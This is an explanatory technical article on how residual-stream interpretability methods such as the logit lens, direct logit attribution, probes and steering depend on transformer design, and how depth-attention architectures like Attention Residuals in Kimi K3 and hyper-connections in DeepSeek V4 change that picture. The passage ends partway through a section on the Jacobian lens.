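# Residual-stream interpretability tools in transformers whose layers attend across depth

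## What the residual stream is and what interpretability tools assume about it

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model consists of a series of layers. In nearly all such models, the layers pass information along through one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, have built many of their tools around the residual stream.

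Two large open-weight model families of 2026 changed this design. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 lets layers attend over the outputs of earlier layers, a technique called Attention Residuals (AttnRes). *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, on Sebastian Raschka's website, describes AttnRes as K3's only component change not aimed at efficiency. DeepSeek V4 carries several streams in parallel and mixes them through manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). Which existing interpretability tools still work on these models depends on what each one assumes about the old design.

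### The running sum

The stream starts as the token embedding, a vector that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. This vector has from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has two modules. Attention uses several heads in parallel to bring information from earlier tokens' vectors into the current one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately, using a wide intermediate row of neurons. Papers on the newer designs often call each module a layer, but "sublayer" is less ambiguous. After the last sublayer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

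Before a sublayer uses a vector, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. In pre-normalisation (PreNorm), this step changes only the sublayer's copy, not the stream itself. PreNorm is now the dominant arrangement, according to the Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026), which introduced AttnRes.

Number the sublayers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $h_l$ be the vector that enters sublayer $l$, and let $f_l$ be everything the sublayer does to it, normalisation included. The ordinary residual update is

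$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l),$$

where $h_1$ is the token embedding. (An attention sublayer also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.) Substituting the equation into itself gives $h_3 = h_1 + f_1(h_1) + f_2(h_2)$, and in general

$$h_l = h_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{l-1} f_i(h_i).$$

Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$. The residual stream entering sublayer $l$ is then the sum $h_l = v_0 + v_1 + \dots + v_{l-1}$. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) calls this view of the stream as a sum central to mechanistic interpretability, because it splits a model's computation into contributions from individual components.

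### Reading and writing

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of describing the stream. A sublayer "reads" by applying a matrix to the stream and "writes" by applying another matrix to its result and adding that back. The stream is a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and it carries everything that one sublayer passes to another at the same token.

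A sublayer can write to some directions of the residual stream and leave the rest unchanged, so the stream can carry different pieces of information at once. This is easiest for attention heads, which often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions each. Information written to the stream stays there until a later sublayer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such removal in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, as expected if a neuron erases what it detects.

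An attention layer's output can also be split by head. Textbooks describe attention as concatenating the results of all heads and multiplying by one large output matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products, so the unrolled sum can include a separate term for each head.

If an early sublayer writes to the residual stream with matrix $W_O$ and a later one reads from it with matrix $W_I$, the product $W_I W_O$ gives the virtual weights between them. These describe how strongly the later sublayer picks up what the earlier one wrote, however many sublayers lie in between. An analyst can calculate them from the model's weights without running the model.

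Elhage and colleagues worked this picture out in full only for models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The nonlinear step inside an MLP prevents the matrices on either side of it from being multiplied together. Normalisation is a smaller problem, since most of it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. What remains is division by a single number that changes with the input, which makes it hard to compare paths that run through different sets of layers.

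"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" expected the residual stream to be unusually hard to interpret because it carries messages between far more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many again. For this reason, the paper preferred to separate the messages using virtual weights, whereas later work seems more willing to study the stream directly.

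### Four properties under one name

The term "residual stream" now refers to several properties at once, which did little harm while large models had all of them. For example, an experimenter can swap a module's output in any network, additive or not, but *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) credits the additive structure with facilitating both the logit lens, which decodes intermediate vectors into words, and causal mediation analysis, which swaps activations and observes the effect. Separating four properties makes it easier to see such differences in what each tool needs. The division below and the right-hand column of the table that follows it are derived from the equations and the tools' definitions, and are not published findings.

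*Additivity* means that a sublayer's input $h_l$ is a sum of separate contributions $v_i$ from earlier sublayers, so an analyst can examine each contribution separately. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses that additive does not mean linear. Changing one term also changes later terms in ways that can't be predicted from the sum.

With *fixed coefficients*, each term enters the sum with weight one, for every reader and every text. The output of sublayer 5 contributes the same vector to the input of sublayer 6 as to the input of sublayer 60. Normalisation rescales the terms but keeps their proportions, because a given reader at a given token divides the whole sum by one number. A design can be additive without fixed coefficients. Highway networks, a forerunner of today's residual networks, scale both the old vector and the new output with learned gates before adding them. AttnRes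 also lacks fixed coefficients, since its input has the form $\sum_i \alpha_{i\to l}\, v_i$, with weights that vary with the reader and the token. The Kimi Team consider equal weights a defect because the stream grows with depth, so late sublayers have to produce ever larger outputs to influence it.

*Single-vector state* means that, apart from the keys and values that attention has stored for earlier tokens, the one vector $h_l$ holds everything that sublayer $l$ and its successors can receive from the sublayers before it at that token. For example, suppose a two-dimensional embedding is $(1, 0)$, attention adds $(0, 2)$, and the MLP adds $(-1, 1)$. The stream is now $(0, 3)$, and later sublayers would receive the same vector if the first coordinate had always been zero. The Kimi Team object to this, describing the ordinary stream as "a single compressed state" from which deeper layers cannot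 selectively recover what the summing lost. It is convenient for interpretability work, though, because there is only one vector to examine.

This property does not depend on additivity either. A plain feed-forward network, in which each layer sees only the previous layer's output, has a single-vector state but no running sum. AttnRes is the reverse case, because each input is still a sum but later sublayers can access the separate terms and reweight them.

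*Shared basis* means that a direction in the space can be compared across layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves as before, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to have a meaning. But the rotation must be the same at every depth. In a network without residual connections, one could rotate the space between layers 5 and 6 and compensate in those two layers alone. In a transformer, the vector from below layer 5 passes straight through to the later layers, so a rotation at one depth would misalign it with everything added afterwards. The additions therefore tie all depths to one coordinate system, but only experiments can show whether a direction *means* the same thing at layer 10 and at layer 50.

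### What each family of tools needs

Most tools read or change the stream at one layer and one token. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) is typical. At each layer, the study multiplied the stream vector $h_l$ by the unembedding matrix, which is the simplest form of the logit lens, and trained a logistic-regression probe on the same vector to detect hazards. To steer the model, it averaged the stream vectors for hazards the model had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, scaled the difference to unit length and added a multiple of it to $h_l$ at the best layer. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a system for running probes on live models, calls the residual stream the standard site for probing.

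Some definitions include this assumption. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) requires a lens to read only the residual stream, through a fixed map. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained and analyzed a small mHC model. They write that most existing techniques implicitly assume a single stream and so do not transfer directly to models with several.

| Tool family | What it does | Properties it needs |
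|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Decode an intermediate stream vector into scores over the vocabulary | Single-vector state; shared basis for the logit lens; also additivity and fixed coefficients if the result is to count as an unfinished version of the final prediction |
| Direct logit attribution | Multiplies the output of one sublayer or head by the unembedding to get its share of a logit | Additivity and fixed coefficients |
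| Activation patching | Replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in the model's output | None for the output of one sublayer; single-vector state for a patch to the whole stream; additivity and fixed coefficients for a patch to the path between two sublayers |
| Probes | Predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from an activation with a small trained classifier | None to show that the property is decodable at one place; single-vector state to conclude that it is missing; shared basis to reuse the probe at another layer |
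| Sparse dictionaries | Rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of a large learned list | None to decompose one activation; single-vector state for completeness; shared basis to match features across layers; additivity and fixed coefficients to trace one feature's effect on another |
| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the stream | Single-vector state and fixed coefficients, so that every later sublayer receives the same push; shared basis if the direction comes from another layer |

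Direct logit attribution is the clearest example of a tool that uses this sum. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives it by treating the final logit as a linear function of the accumulated layer outputs, which gives each output its own share of the logit. Strictly, this holds only once the analyst freezes the scale of the final normalisation. Let $u$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for some token, $s$ the frozen scale and $L$ the number of sublayers. The logit is then $(u \cdot v_0 + u \cdot v_1 + \dots + u \cdot v_L)/s$, and the shares add up to the full logit. If the output step weighted the $v_i$ unequally, each term would have to be multiplied by its weight for the shares to add up. An analyst who left the weights out would get the wrong shares, with nothing to indicate the error.

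Lenses rely on the shared basis to different degrees. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to a vector from the middle of the network, as if that vector were already in the format of the last layer. The tuned lens drops this assumption and fits an affine map (a matrix and an offset) for each layer to predict the final output, which compensates for the processing still to come. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the older, untrained logit lens to avoid this compensation, because the study was about how close the stream already is at each layer to a state from which the answer can be read. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a third variant, the Jacobian lens, as using the average derivative of the top of the network with respect to the layer in question. All three lenses take one vector per token and layer as input.

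The assumption that a single vector carries a token's state from layer to layer matters most when a tool finds nothing. If a good probe for some fact fails on the stream at layer 30 of an ordinary transformer, that is evidence, to the extent the probe can be trusted, that later layers cannot get the fact from earlier work at this token. They would have to get it from other tokens or compute it again. If layer 31 can also read the output of layer 4 directly, the same failure is much weaker evidence. The change in design matters much less for a successful probe, because the information it found is in the stream either way.

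### The argument over Kimi K3

In 2026, commenters on a forum popular with AI safety researchers discussed whether Kimi K3's design makes a model easier or harder to understand, and one thought it makes it easier. Interpretability researchers have made heavy use of attention patterns, the tables of weights that show which tokens a head draws on, because these are among the few numbers inside a model that are meaningful at first sight. Depth had no equivalent, so researchers had to reconstruct indirectly which earlier layers a given layer relied on. With AttnRes, the weights over earlier outputs are part of the computation, so one can plausibly read off which of those outputs a module draws on.

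Another commenter saw a major loss, because if layers can reach back to stored outputs, no single vector separates the earlier part of the model from the later part. In this commenter's view, the residual stream was very valuable as a clear target because everything that mattered had to be in it. A third agreed with this reading of the design. Someone also remarked that interpretability plans that depended on architectures not changing would probably fail anyway, and hoped that work on models without a residual stream would yield methods that generalise better.

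The participants then drew an analogy with sequence models. Mamba and similar architectures compress all the preceding text into one accumulating state, much as the residual stream compresses depth, whereas softmax attention keeps a separate entry for every token. The optimist argued that attention is more interpretable because it already keeps tokens separate. The reply was that researchers have simply worked much more on attention, and that individual keys and values are not bottlenecks in the way the stream is, unless the whole cache is treated as the object of study. A further objection was that a human reader can make sense of an attention weight between two words because they know the words, but nobody has an intuition for layer 18 or layer 52, so a weight showing how much layer 52 draws on layer 18's output is harder to interpret.

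*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) reports an early experiment on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with Block AttnRes, which saves resources by attending over sums of whole blocks of layers. The sources with the largest average weights were not the ones whose removal did the most damage, so the weights may not show which sources matter most. The experiment covered only one small model on a synthetic lookup task, and attention weights over tokens have long had the same weakness but still have some use.

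The Kimi Team found that about eight blocks recover most of the benefit of AttnRes, which means storing roughly eight vectors per token. Together these vectors are still a complete target, and each may be less crowded than the old stream because it covers fewer layers. But anyone using a tool that expects one vector has to choose which of them to use, or work out how to use them all.

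## How layers read earlier layers directly

How an interpretability tool should use the stored vectors depends on how the model combines them. In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) describe each design by two operations, a read and a write. Before each sublayer, the read forms the sublayer's input from what earlier sublayers left at that token. Afterwards, the write stores the sublayer's output. In an ordinary transformer, the read returns the running sum and the write adds to it.

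### Concatenation and fixed weights

DenseNet, an image-recognition network from 2017, already gave each layer direct access to all earlier outputs. It places them end to end in one long vector, which the layer multiplies by its weights. Cutting the weight matrix into one piece per source turns this product into a sum:

$$W_l\,[v_0; v_1; \dots; v_{l-1}] = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} W_{i\to l}\, v_i.$$

Each pair of source and reader has its own matrix $W_{i\to l}$, so a layer can read different directions from different sources. However, the long vector grows with every layer, and the matrices grow with it.

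DenseFormer, a transformer from 2024, replaces each matrix with a single number:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i\to l}\, v_i.$$

Training fixes these depth weights, so they are the same for every text. The Kimi Team describe DenseFormer as combining the outputs of individual layers, while *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining earlier hidden states, which are themselves running sums of outputs. The difference doesn't affect the properties discussed here, because a weighted sum of running sums is also a weighted sum of outputs, and its weights still don't depend on the text.

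### Attention over depth

AttnRes makes the depth weights depend on the text by applying attention across layers, as transformers already do across tokens. The Kimi Team argued that attention and MLP sublayers may need different mixtures of earlier layers' outputs, but the ordinary residual stream gives both the same one. They also criticized the stream's growth and its loss of detail. Attention over depth takes little compute compared with attention over tokens, because networks have far fewer layers than texts have tokens.

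Each reader $l$ has a learned vector $w_l$, called a pseudo-query, which is as long as the stream is wide. In ordinary attention, the model calculates a query from the current token's activations, but $w_l$ is a fixed parameter. The reader scores each source, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average:

$$s_{i\to l} = w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i), \qquad \alpha_{i\to l} = \frac{e^{s_{i\to l}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{j\to l}}}, \qquad h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i\to l}\, v_i.$$

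RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which can be folded into $w_l$. The key is the normalised source, and the value is the source itself. Normalising the keys prevents a sublayer from getting a large softmax weight just because its output is large. The values are not normalised, so a source with a larger norm still contributes more to the average than a smaller one with the same weight.

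The sublayer then processes $h_l$ and appends its output to the list of sources. This full form of the design has no running sum. After the last sublayer, one more reader combines the sources for the unembedding. All pseudo-queries are initialized to zero, so every source starts with the same weight. The Kimi Team found this initialization necessary for stable training.

Full AttnRes, which stores every sublayer output, is awkward for very large models. Developers spread the layers of such models over many machines, so each output would have to travel to all the machines that hold later layers. Block AttnRes reduces this traffic by dividing the sublayers into $N$ blocks. Inside a block, outputs add up as in an ordinary transformer, and the model keeps only their sum:

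$$b_n = \sum_{j \in \text{block } n} v_j.$$

A reader in block $n$ attends over the embedding $b_0$, the finished sums $b_1, \dots, b_{n-1}$ and the partial sum of its own block. The first sublayer has no partial sum to read. With one sublayer per block, this scheme is Full AttnRes. If the whole network is a single block, it is an ordinary transformer, except that the embedding has its own weight.

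The Kimi Team also counted how much data each design moves in and out of memory per sublayer in a typical configuration, in units of one stream-width vector. The ordinary residual connection moves 3, Block AttnRes 5.5, Full AttnRes 24, and mHC with four streams 34.

### Several parallel streams

Hyper-connections (HC) keep the running sum but have several of them. The state is a matrix $X_l$ with $n$ rows, each of which is a stream as wide as the sublayer's input. For every sublayer there are three maps: a row $A_l$ of $n$ numbers for reading, a column $C_l$ of $n$ numbers for writing, and an $n \times n$ matrix $B_l$ for mixing the streams. The update is

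$$h_l^\top = A_l X_l, \qquad X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, f_l(h_l)^\top.$$

The extra streams add little computation because the sublayer's input $h_l$ is no wider than before. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its model series, cites this low overhead as the attraction of HC, but reports that training often became unstable when many layers were stacked.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections fix this problem by forcing each $B_l$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to one. Such a matrix can't enlarge the state, and products of these matrices are also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds at any depth. A sigmoid keeps the entries of $A_l$ between 0 and 1, and a doubled sigmoid keeps those of $C_l$ between 0 and 2, so contributions can't cancel through opposite signs in these maps.

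All three maps have a fixed part and a part that the model computes from the current state and scales by a learned factor that starts small. To obtain $B_l$, the model exponentiates a raw matrix, then alternately rescales its columns and rows for 20 rounds.

AttnRes keeps separate copies of what it stores, while mHC adds new outputs into a state of fixed size. González-Martínez and colleagues therefore call AttnRes an explicit depth mixer and mHC an implicit one. The difference is smaller from the point of view of a single reader, as unrolling the update shows. The calculation that follows is a derivation from the published rules, not a published finding. Write the starting state as $C_0 v_0^\top$, where $C_0$ is a column of ones if every stream starts as a copy of the embedding. Then

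$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} c_{i\to l}\, v_i, \qquad c_{i\to l} = A_l\, B_{l-1} B_{l-2} \cdots B_{i+1}\, C_i.$$

Each $c_{i\to l}$ is a single number. The input is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, as in DenseFormer and AttnRes, but each weight depends on every mixing step between the source and the layer that reads it.

In a model with two streams, a sublayer might write its output to them with weights $C_i = (1, 0.5)$. A mixing step that moves a fifth of each stream into the other changes these weights to $(0.9, 0.6)$. A later layer that reads the streams with weights $A_l = (0.9, 0.3)$ then receives the output with coefficient 0.99, while one that reads with weights $(0.1, 0.9)$ receives it with coefficient 0.63.

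The amounts add up to 1.5 both before and after the mixing, because the columns of $B_l$ sum to one. The sum of all streams therefore behaves like an ordinary residual stream, to which each sublayer adds its output times the sum of the entries of $C_l$. In practice this holds only approximately, because the 20 rounds end by rescaling the rows, which can leave the column sums slightly different from one. If the mixing is strong enough to even out the streams, all readers also receive old outputs in the same proportions. Whether trained mHC models mix this strongly has to be measured.

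### What AttnRes gained in training

The Kimi Team's largest comparison used the Kimi Linear architecture, which has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. The team trained it with and without Block AttnRes on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 54 sublayers formed nine blocks of six, and the embedding brought the number of sources to ten.

The AttnRes version scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other, MMLU-Pro. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of about 200 hard science questions, where the score rose from 36.9 to 44.4. The score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 53.5 to 57.1, and most other gains were between 0.2 and 3 points. Because only one model of each kind was compared and GPQA-Diamond is a small test, the consistency of the gains is more convincing than the size of any one of them.

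In the ordinary model, layer outputs grew steadily with depth, which is consistent with the Kimi Team's criticism of equal weights. With Block AttnRes, they grew within each block and fell back at the next boundary. The design added less than 4% to training time when the layers were spread over several machines, and less than 2% to latency in typical use.

The often-quoted compute advantage of 1.25 times comes from a separate experiment on much smaller models, with 194 to 528 million active parameters. The Kimi Team fitted curves of loss, a measure of prediction error on held-out text, against training compute. At the upper end of the range, Block AttnRes reached a loss of 1.692 and the ordinary design reached 1.714. The ordinary design would have needed about 1.25 times as much compute to match Block AttnRes. The team had chosen the training settings to suit the ordinary design, which if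 anything put AttnRes at a disadvantage. mHC did about as well as Block AttnRes in these runs.

Other teams have mostly found the same, with different sizes of gain:

- Qin and colleagues put the compute advantage at 1.35 times for AttnRes and 1.30 for mHC.
- Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, trained half-billion-parameter models and got an average loss of 2.973 with Block AttnRes, against 2.997 without it.
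- Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, found that AttnRes lowered the loss of a one-billion-parameter model from 2.894 to 2.759. On a second body of text, however, their one-billion-parameter AttnRes model did worse than the ordinary transformer. The runs on that second text started from random pseudo-queries rather than zeros, so they don't test the design as the Kimi Team specified it.

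Each of these papers proposes its own improvement on AttnRes, and González-Martínez and colleagues report that theirs beats both AttnRes and mHC at two model sizes. Some form of depth mixing will probably last, but the exact formula could easily change, which is a reason to prefer tools that depend on the formula as little as possible.

### What the released models use

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report, says the company built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model on two designs, Attention Residuals and Kimi Delta Attention, which is a more efficient way to attend over tokens. In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) credits the model's architecture, training recipe and data together with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, so that figure doesn't show how much Attention Residuals contributed.

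K3 has 93 layers and a stream width of 7,168, according to the Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough by the developers of software for running large models, lists seven blocks of 12 layers and a last block of 9. The number of sources therefore grows from two in the first block (the embedding and the partial sum) to nine in the last.

SGLang's count is one read per layer. Su found 186 active pseudo-queries in the released weights, which is consistent with a separate read before every attention sublayer and every MLP, plus one at the output. The first read has only the embedding to choose from, so its query has no effect. The higher count is the relevant one for interpretability because a layer's attention sublayer and MLP can receive different mixtures.

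Su also found that K3's queries use their coordinates unevenly. By an entropy-based measure, the average query effectively used about 603 of its 7,168 coordinates. Su took this as a hint that scoring needs much less than the full width, then trained models whose readers score only the last part of each source. These models did better than standard AttnRes.

Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the main change in attention is that 24 of the 93 layers now attend to a selection of up to 2,048 earlier tokens instead of all of them. The notes don't explicitly state that K3.1 Pro still uses AttnRes, but it probably does, since they mention no change to the residual path.

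DeepSeek uses mHC in both V4 preview models, V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (284 billion). *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* mentions a four-stream mHC path in GLM-5.3-Flash, so the design has spread beyond DeepSeek.

### Why the softmax denominator drops out

All the softmax weights share a denominator, so removing one source changes the weights of all the others. This seems to make it hard to study one source at a time, but a normalisation step follows the mix. The Kimi Team's code applies the usual normalisation to $h_l$ before attention or the MLP, and González-Martínez and colleagues include the step explicitly in their equations. The consequences below are derivations from these rules, not published findings.

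Let $F_l$ be what sublayer $l$ does after its normalisation, so that $f_l(h_l) = F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$. Normalisation removes overall scale: for any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{Norm}(c\,x) = \mathrm{Norm}(x)$. (A tiny constant inside the formula, which prevents division by zero, makes this slightly inexact for vectors close to zero.) Every depth weight of a given reader has the same denominator, so dividing by it only rescales the whole mix, and the normalisation undoes the rescaling:

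$$f_l(h_l) = F_l\Big(\mathrm{Norm}\Big(\sum_{i} g_{i\to l}\, v_i\Big)\Big), \qquad g_{i\to l} = \exp\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big).$$

The number $g_{i\to l}$ can be called the gain of source $i$ at reader $l$. It depends only on that source and reader, so each reader's input is, up to scale, a sum of the sources, each multiplied by its gain at that reader. The Kimi Team use nearly this form in a table of designs, where they write the AttnRes input as proportional to the sum without its denominator.

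A two-dimensional example shows the cancellation. Let the sources be $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the query be $(1, 0)$. Normalising the sources gives $(1.414, 0)$, $(0, 1.414)$ and $(1, 1)$, so their scores are 1.414, 0 and 1.

| Source | Score | Gain | Weight | Weight without the second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$ | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.525 | 0.602 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.128 | – |
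| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 2.718 | 0.347 | 0.398 |

The sublayer's input is $(1.398, 0.475)$. Removing the second source raises the other two weights and changes the input to $(1.602, 0.398)$. Without the softmax, the sum weighted by the gains is $4.113\,(2,0) + (0,1) + 2.718\,(1,1) = (10.945, 3.718)$, and deleting the second term leaves $(10.945, 2.718)$. This points in the same direction as $(1.602, 0.398)$, since the second coordinate is 0.248 times the first in both. The two are therefore identical after normalisation, so removing a source from one read is the same as deleting its term from the sum.

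In the example, the weight of the third source rose from 0.347 to 0.398, although the reader treated that source as before. The ratio between two weights is safer to interpret than either weight alone because it equals the ratio of the gains.

The denominator also differs from token to token. This causes no trouble in attention sublayers, because the model normalises each token's vector before the tokens interact.

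The key is a normalised source, so the gain depends only on the source's direction. Ignoring the norm's learned scale, the score is $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert w_l\rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the source and the query and $d$ is the width of the stream. Doubling a source doubles its contribution but does not change its gain. A change at right angles to the query affects the gain only indirectly, by making the source longer and so turning it away from the query.

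At the start of training, all queries are zero, so every gain is one and each reader receives the ordinary running sum up to scale. Because of the cancellation, both AttnRes and Block AttnRes models start out computing the same function as an ordinary PreNorm transformer. Random initial queries break this equivalence, which may be part of why the Kimi Team saw unstable training without zero initialization.

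It also casts doubt on the Kimi Team's view that the softmax did slightly better than separate sigmoid weights for each source because it makes the sources compete. The competition acts only through the denominator, which doesn't affect what the sublayer computes. It doesn't affect how the model learns either, because two formulas for the same function have the same gradients. A more likely cause is that the exponential can make one gain many times larger than another more easily than the sigmoid, which never exceeds one.

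### Where the cancellation fails

The result applies to one read at a time. If an analyst removes a source from every reader, later sublayers compute different outputs. Those outputs are also sources, and the gains change with them. Removing an earlier term from the residual sum in any transformer also changes the later terms.

Input-dependent queries are a more serious obstacle. The denominator still cancels, but if the model calculates the query from its current hidden state, every gain depends on whatever went into that state. Removing one source then changes the query, which changes the gains of the others. The Kimi Team tried such queries and got a lower loss, but rejected them because they require an extra matrix and slower memory access. A later model could adopt them if hardware makes these drawbacks acceptable.

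The softmax denominator no longer cancels when different groups of channels have separate softmaxes. Luo and colleagues cut the stream into slices, usually eight, and compute a separate mixture of sources for each. Each slice then has its own denominator, and the normalisation that follows can't cancel them all because it divides the whole vector by one number.

Suppose each coordinate in the example above is its own slice. The query for the second coordinate is zero, so that coordinate weights the three sources equally, and the input is $(1.398, 0.667)$. Without the second source, the input is $(1.602, 0.5)$. Deleting the source's term but keeping the old denominators gives $(1.398, 0.333)$, which points in a different direction, so an analyst would have to recompute each slice's softmax to get the right answer. The Kimi Team found that a similar split made their models worse, while Luo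 and colleagues found the opposite, so it is unclear whether future models will have it.

Su's variant scores only part of each source but keeps a single softmax per reader, so the denominator still cancels. Su shows that when the variant also normalises only that part, changing only the other coordinates leaves the weights unchanged. Someone editing activations could then change those coordinates of a source without affecting its gain.

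Block sums cause a different problem, which affects K3. The cancellation applies to the sources, and in Block AttnRes most sources are sums of many outputs. So a given reader applies the same gain to every output in a finished block, and that gain depends on the direction of their sum.

Suppose a block contains the outputs $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the query is again $(1, 0)$. The block sum $(2, 1)$ has a gain of 3.54. Without the second output, the sum is $(2, 0)$ and the gain is 4.11, so the first output counts 16% more. Removing one sublayer's output from a block therefore deletes its term and also rescales everything else in the block. Su points out that during training, outputs in one block can reinforce or cancel each other before the model normalises their sum, so the choice of block boundaries changes the keys.

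In K3, each of the first seven block sums contains 24 sublayer outputs, which share a common gain. Any one output may often have little effect on that gain, but this needs to be checked. Within an unfinished block, each reader receives a different partial sum, so an output's gain differs between readers even if their queries are the same.

The first 12 layers of K3, however, are close to the old design. They have only two sources, the embedding and the partial sum, so each reader's input is an ordinary residual stream in which the embedding has more or less weight than usual.

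### The designs compared

The table below applies the four properties to the update rules. Both the table and the division into properties are derived here, not taken from published findings. Three of the columns follow directly from the formulas, but the shared-basis column needs a short argument. A DenseNet reader has a separate matrix for each source, so if training had rotated one source, the readers could undo the rotation. In all the other designs, a reader multiplies each source or stream by a number and adds the results. Multiplying by a number can't undo a rotation, so sources that the same reader combines must use the same coordinates.

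AttnRes puts less pressure on sources to represent information in the same way than an ordinary residual stream does. That pressure is weak for two sources if no later layer gives much weight to both.

| Design | Additivity | Fixed coefficients | Single-vector state | Shared basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PreNorm transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DenseNet | Only after each reader has applied its matrices | No: one matrix per source and reader | No: all earlier outputs | No |
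| DenseFormer | Yes | No: weights vary with the reader but not with the text | No: all earlier outputs | Yes |
| Full AttnRes | Yes | No: up to scale, each gain depends on the reader and the source's direction | No: the embedding and all earlier outputs | Yes, but looser |
| Block AttnRes (Kimi K3) | Yes | No: outputs in a block share a gain, which depends on their sum | No: the embedding, the finished block sums and the partial sum, at most nine vectors in K3 | Yes within a block, looser between blocks |
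| HC | Yes | No: coefficients depend on the reader and on all the mixing in between, and can be negative | No: several streams | Yes |
| mHC (DeepSeek V4) | Yes | No: as in HC, but never negative | No: several streams, whose sum behaves almost like an ordinary stream with rescaled outputs | Yes |

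## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

In an ordinary transformer, a lens decodes the residual stream entering a layer, and that stream is an unfinished version of the vector the model decodes at the end. With AttnRes or mHC, most of the vectors an analyst could decode instead don't have this relationship to the final vector.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. If $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the lens is

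$$\mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)).$$

This makes sense because of additivity and fixed coefficients, which allow one to split the final vector at any depth:

$$h_{L+1} = \underbrace{v_0 + \dots + v_{l-1}}_{h_l} + \underbrace{v_l + \dots + v_L}_{\text{still to come}}.$$

The lens decodes only the first part, which, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* points out, amounts to assuming that the remaining layers contribute zero. No layers remain after the last reading, so it is the model's actual prediction. The vectors behind two neighbouring readings differ by one sublayer's output.

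Readings from successive layers can show how a prediction forms. *MicroLens* tested Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the last token, the state usually became readable a few layers before the capital, as expected if the model works out the state first and then its capital.

Training fits the unembedding only to complete sums, so a partial sum may not decode to sensible words. An early layer may write information in a form that only later layers can use. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the plain lens's failure at middle layers as well documented, and *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the lens's coarse results to representations drifting from layer to layer.

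The lens works fairly well on GPT-2, but early users found that it produced little of use before the last layers of the small GPT-Neo model. Probes reportedly recovered good predictions from the middle layers of larger GPT-Neo models, which suggests that the information was present but in the wrong format for the unembedding.

### Two fitted lenses

The tuned lens (2023) corrects the format of $h_l$ by decoding $A_l h_l + b_l$ instead. Fitting the matrix $A_l$ and the offset $b_l$ for every layer requires a lot of training data.

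Readings from a tuned lens can also contain information beyond the prediction. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about images and recorded only the lens's scores for the two answers at each layer. Simple probes could use these few scores to recover much about the image that the models had not been asked about.

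The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces training with derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to $h_l$ at token $t$ passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, also affects later tokens. The matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) describes this effect on the final vector at each token $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The lens averages it over positions and about 1,000 prompts, then puts the average in place of all the remaining layers:

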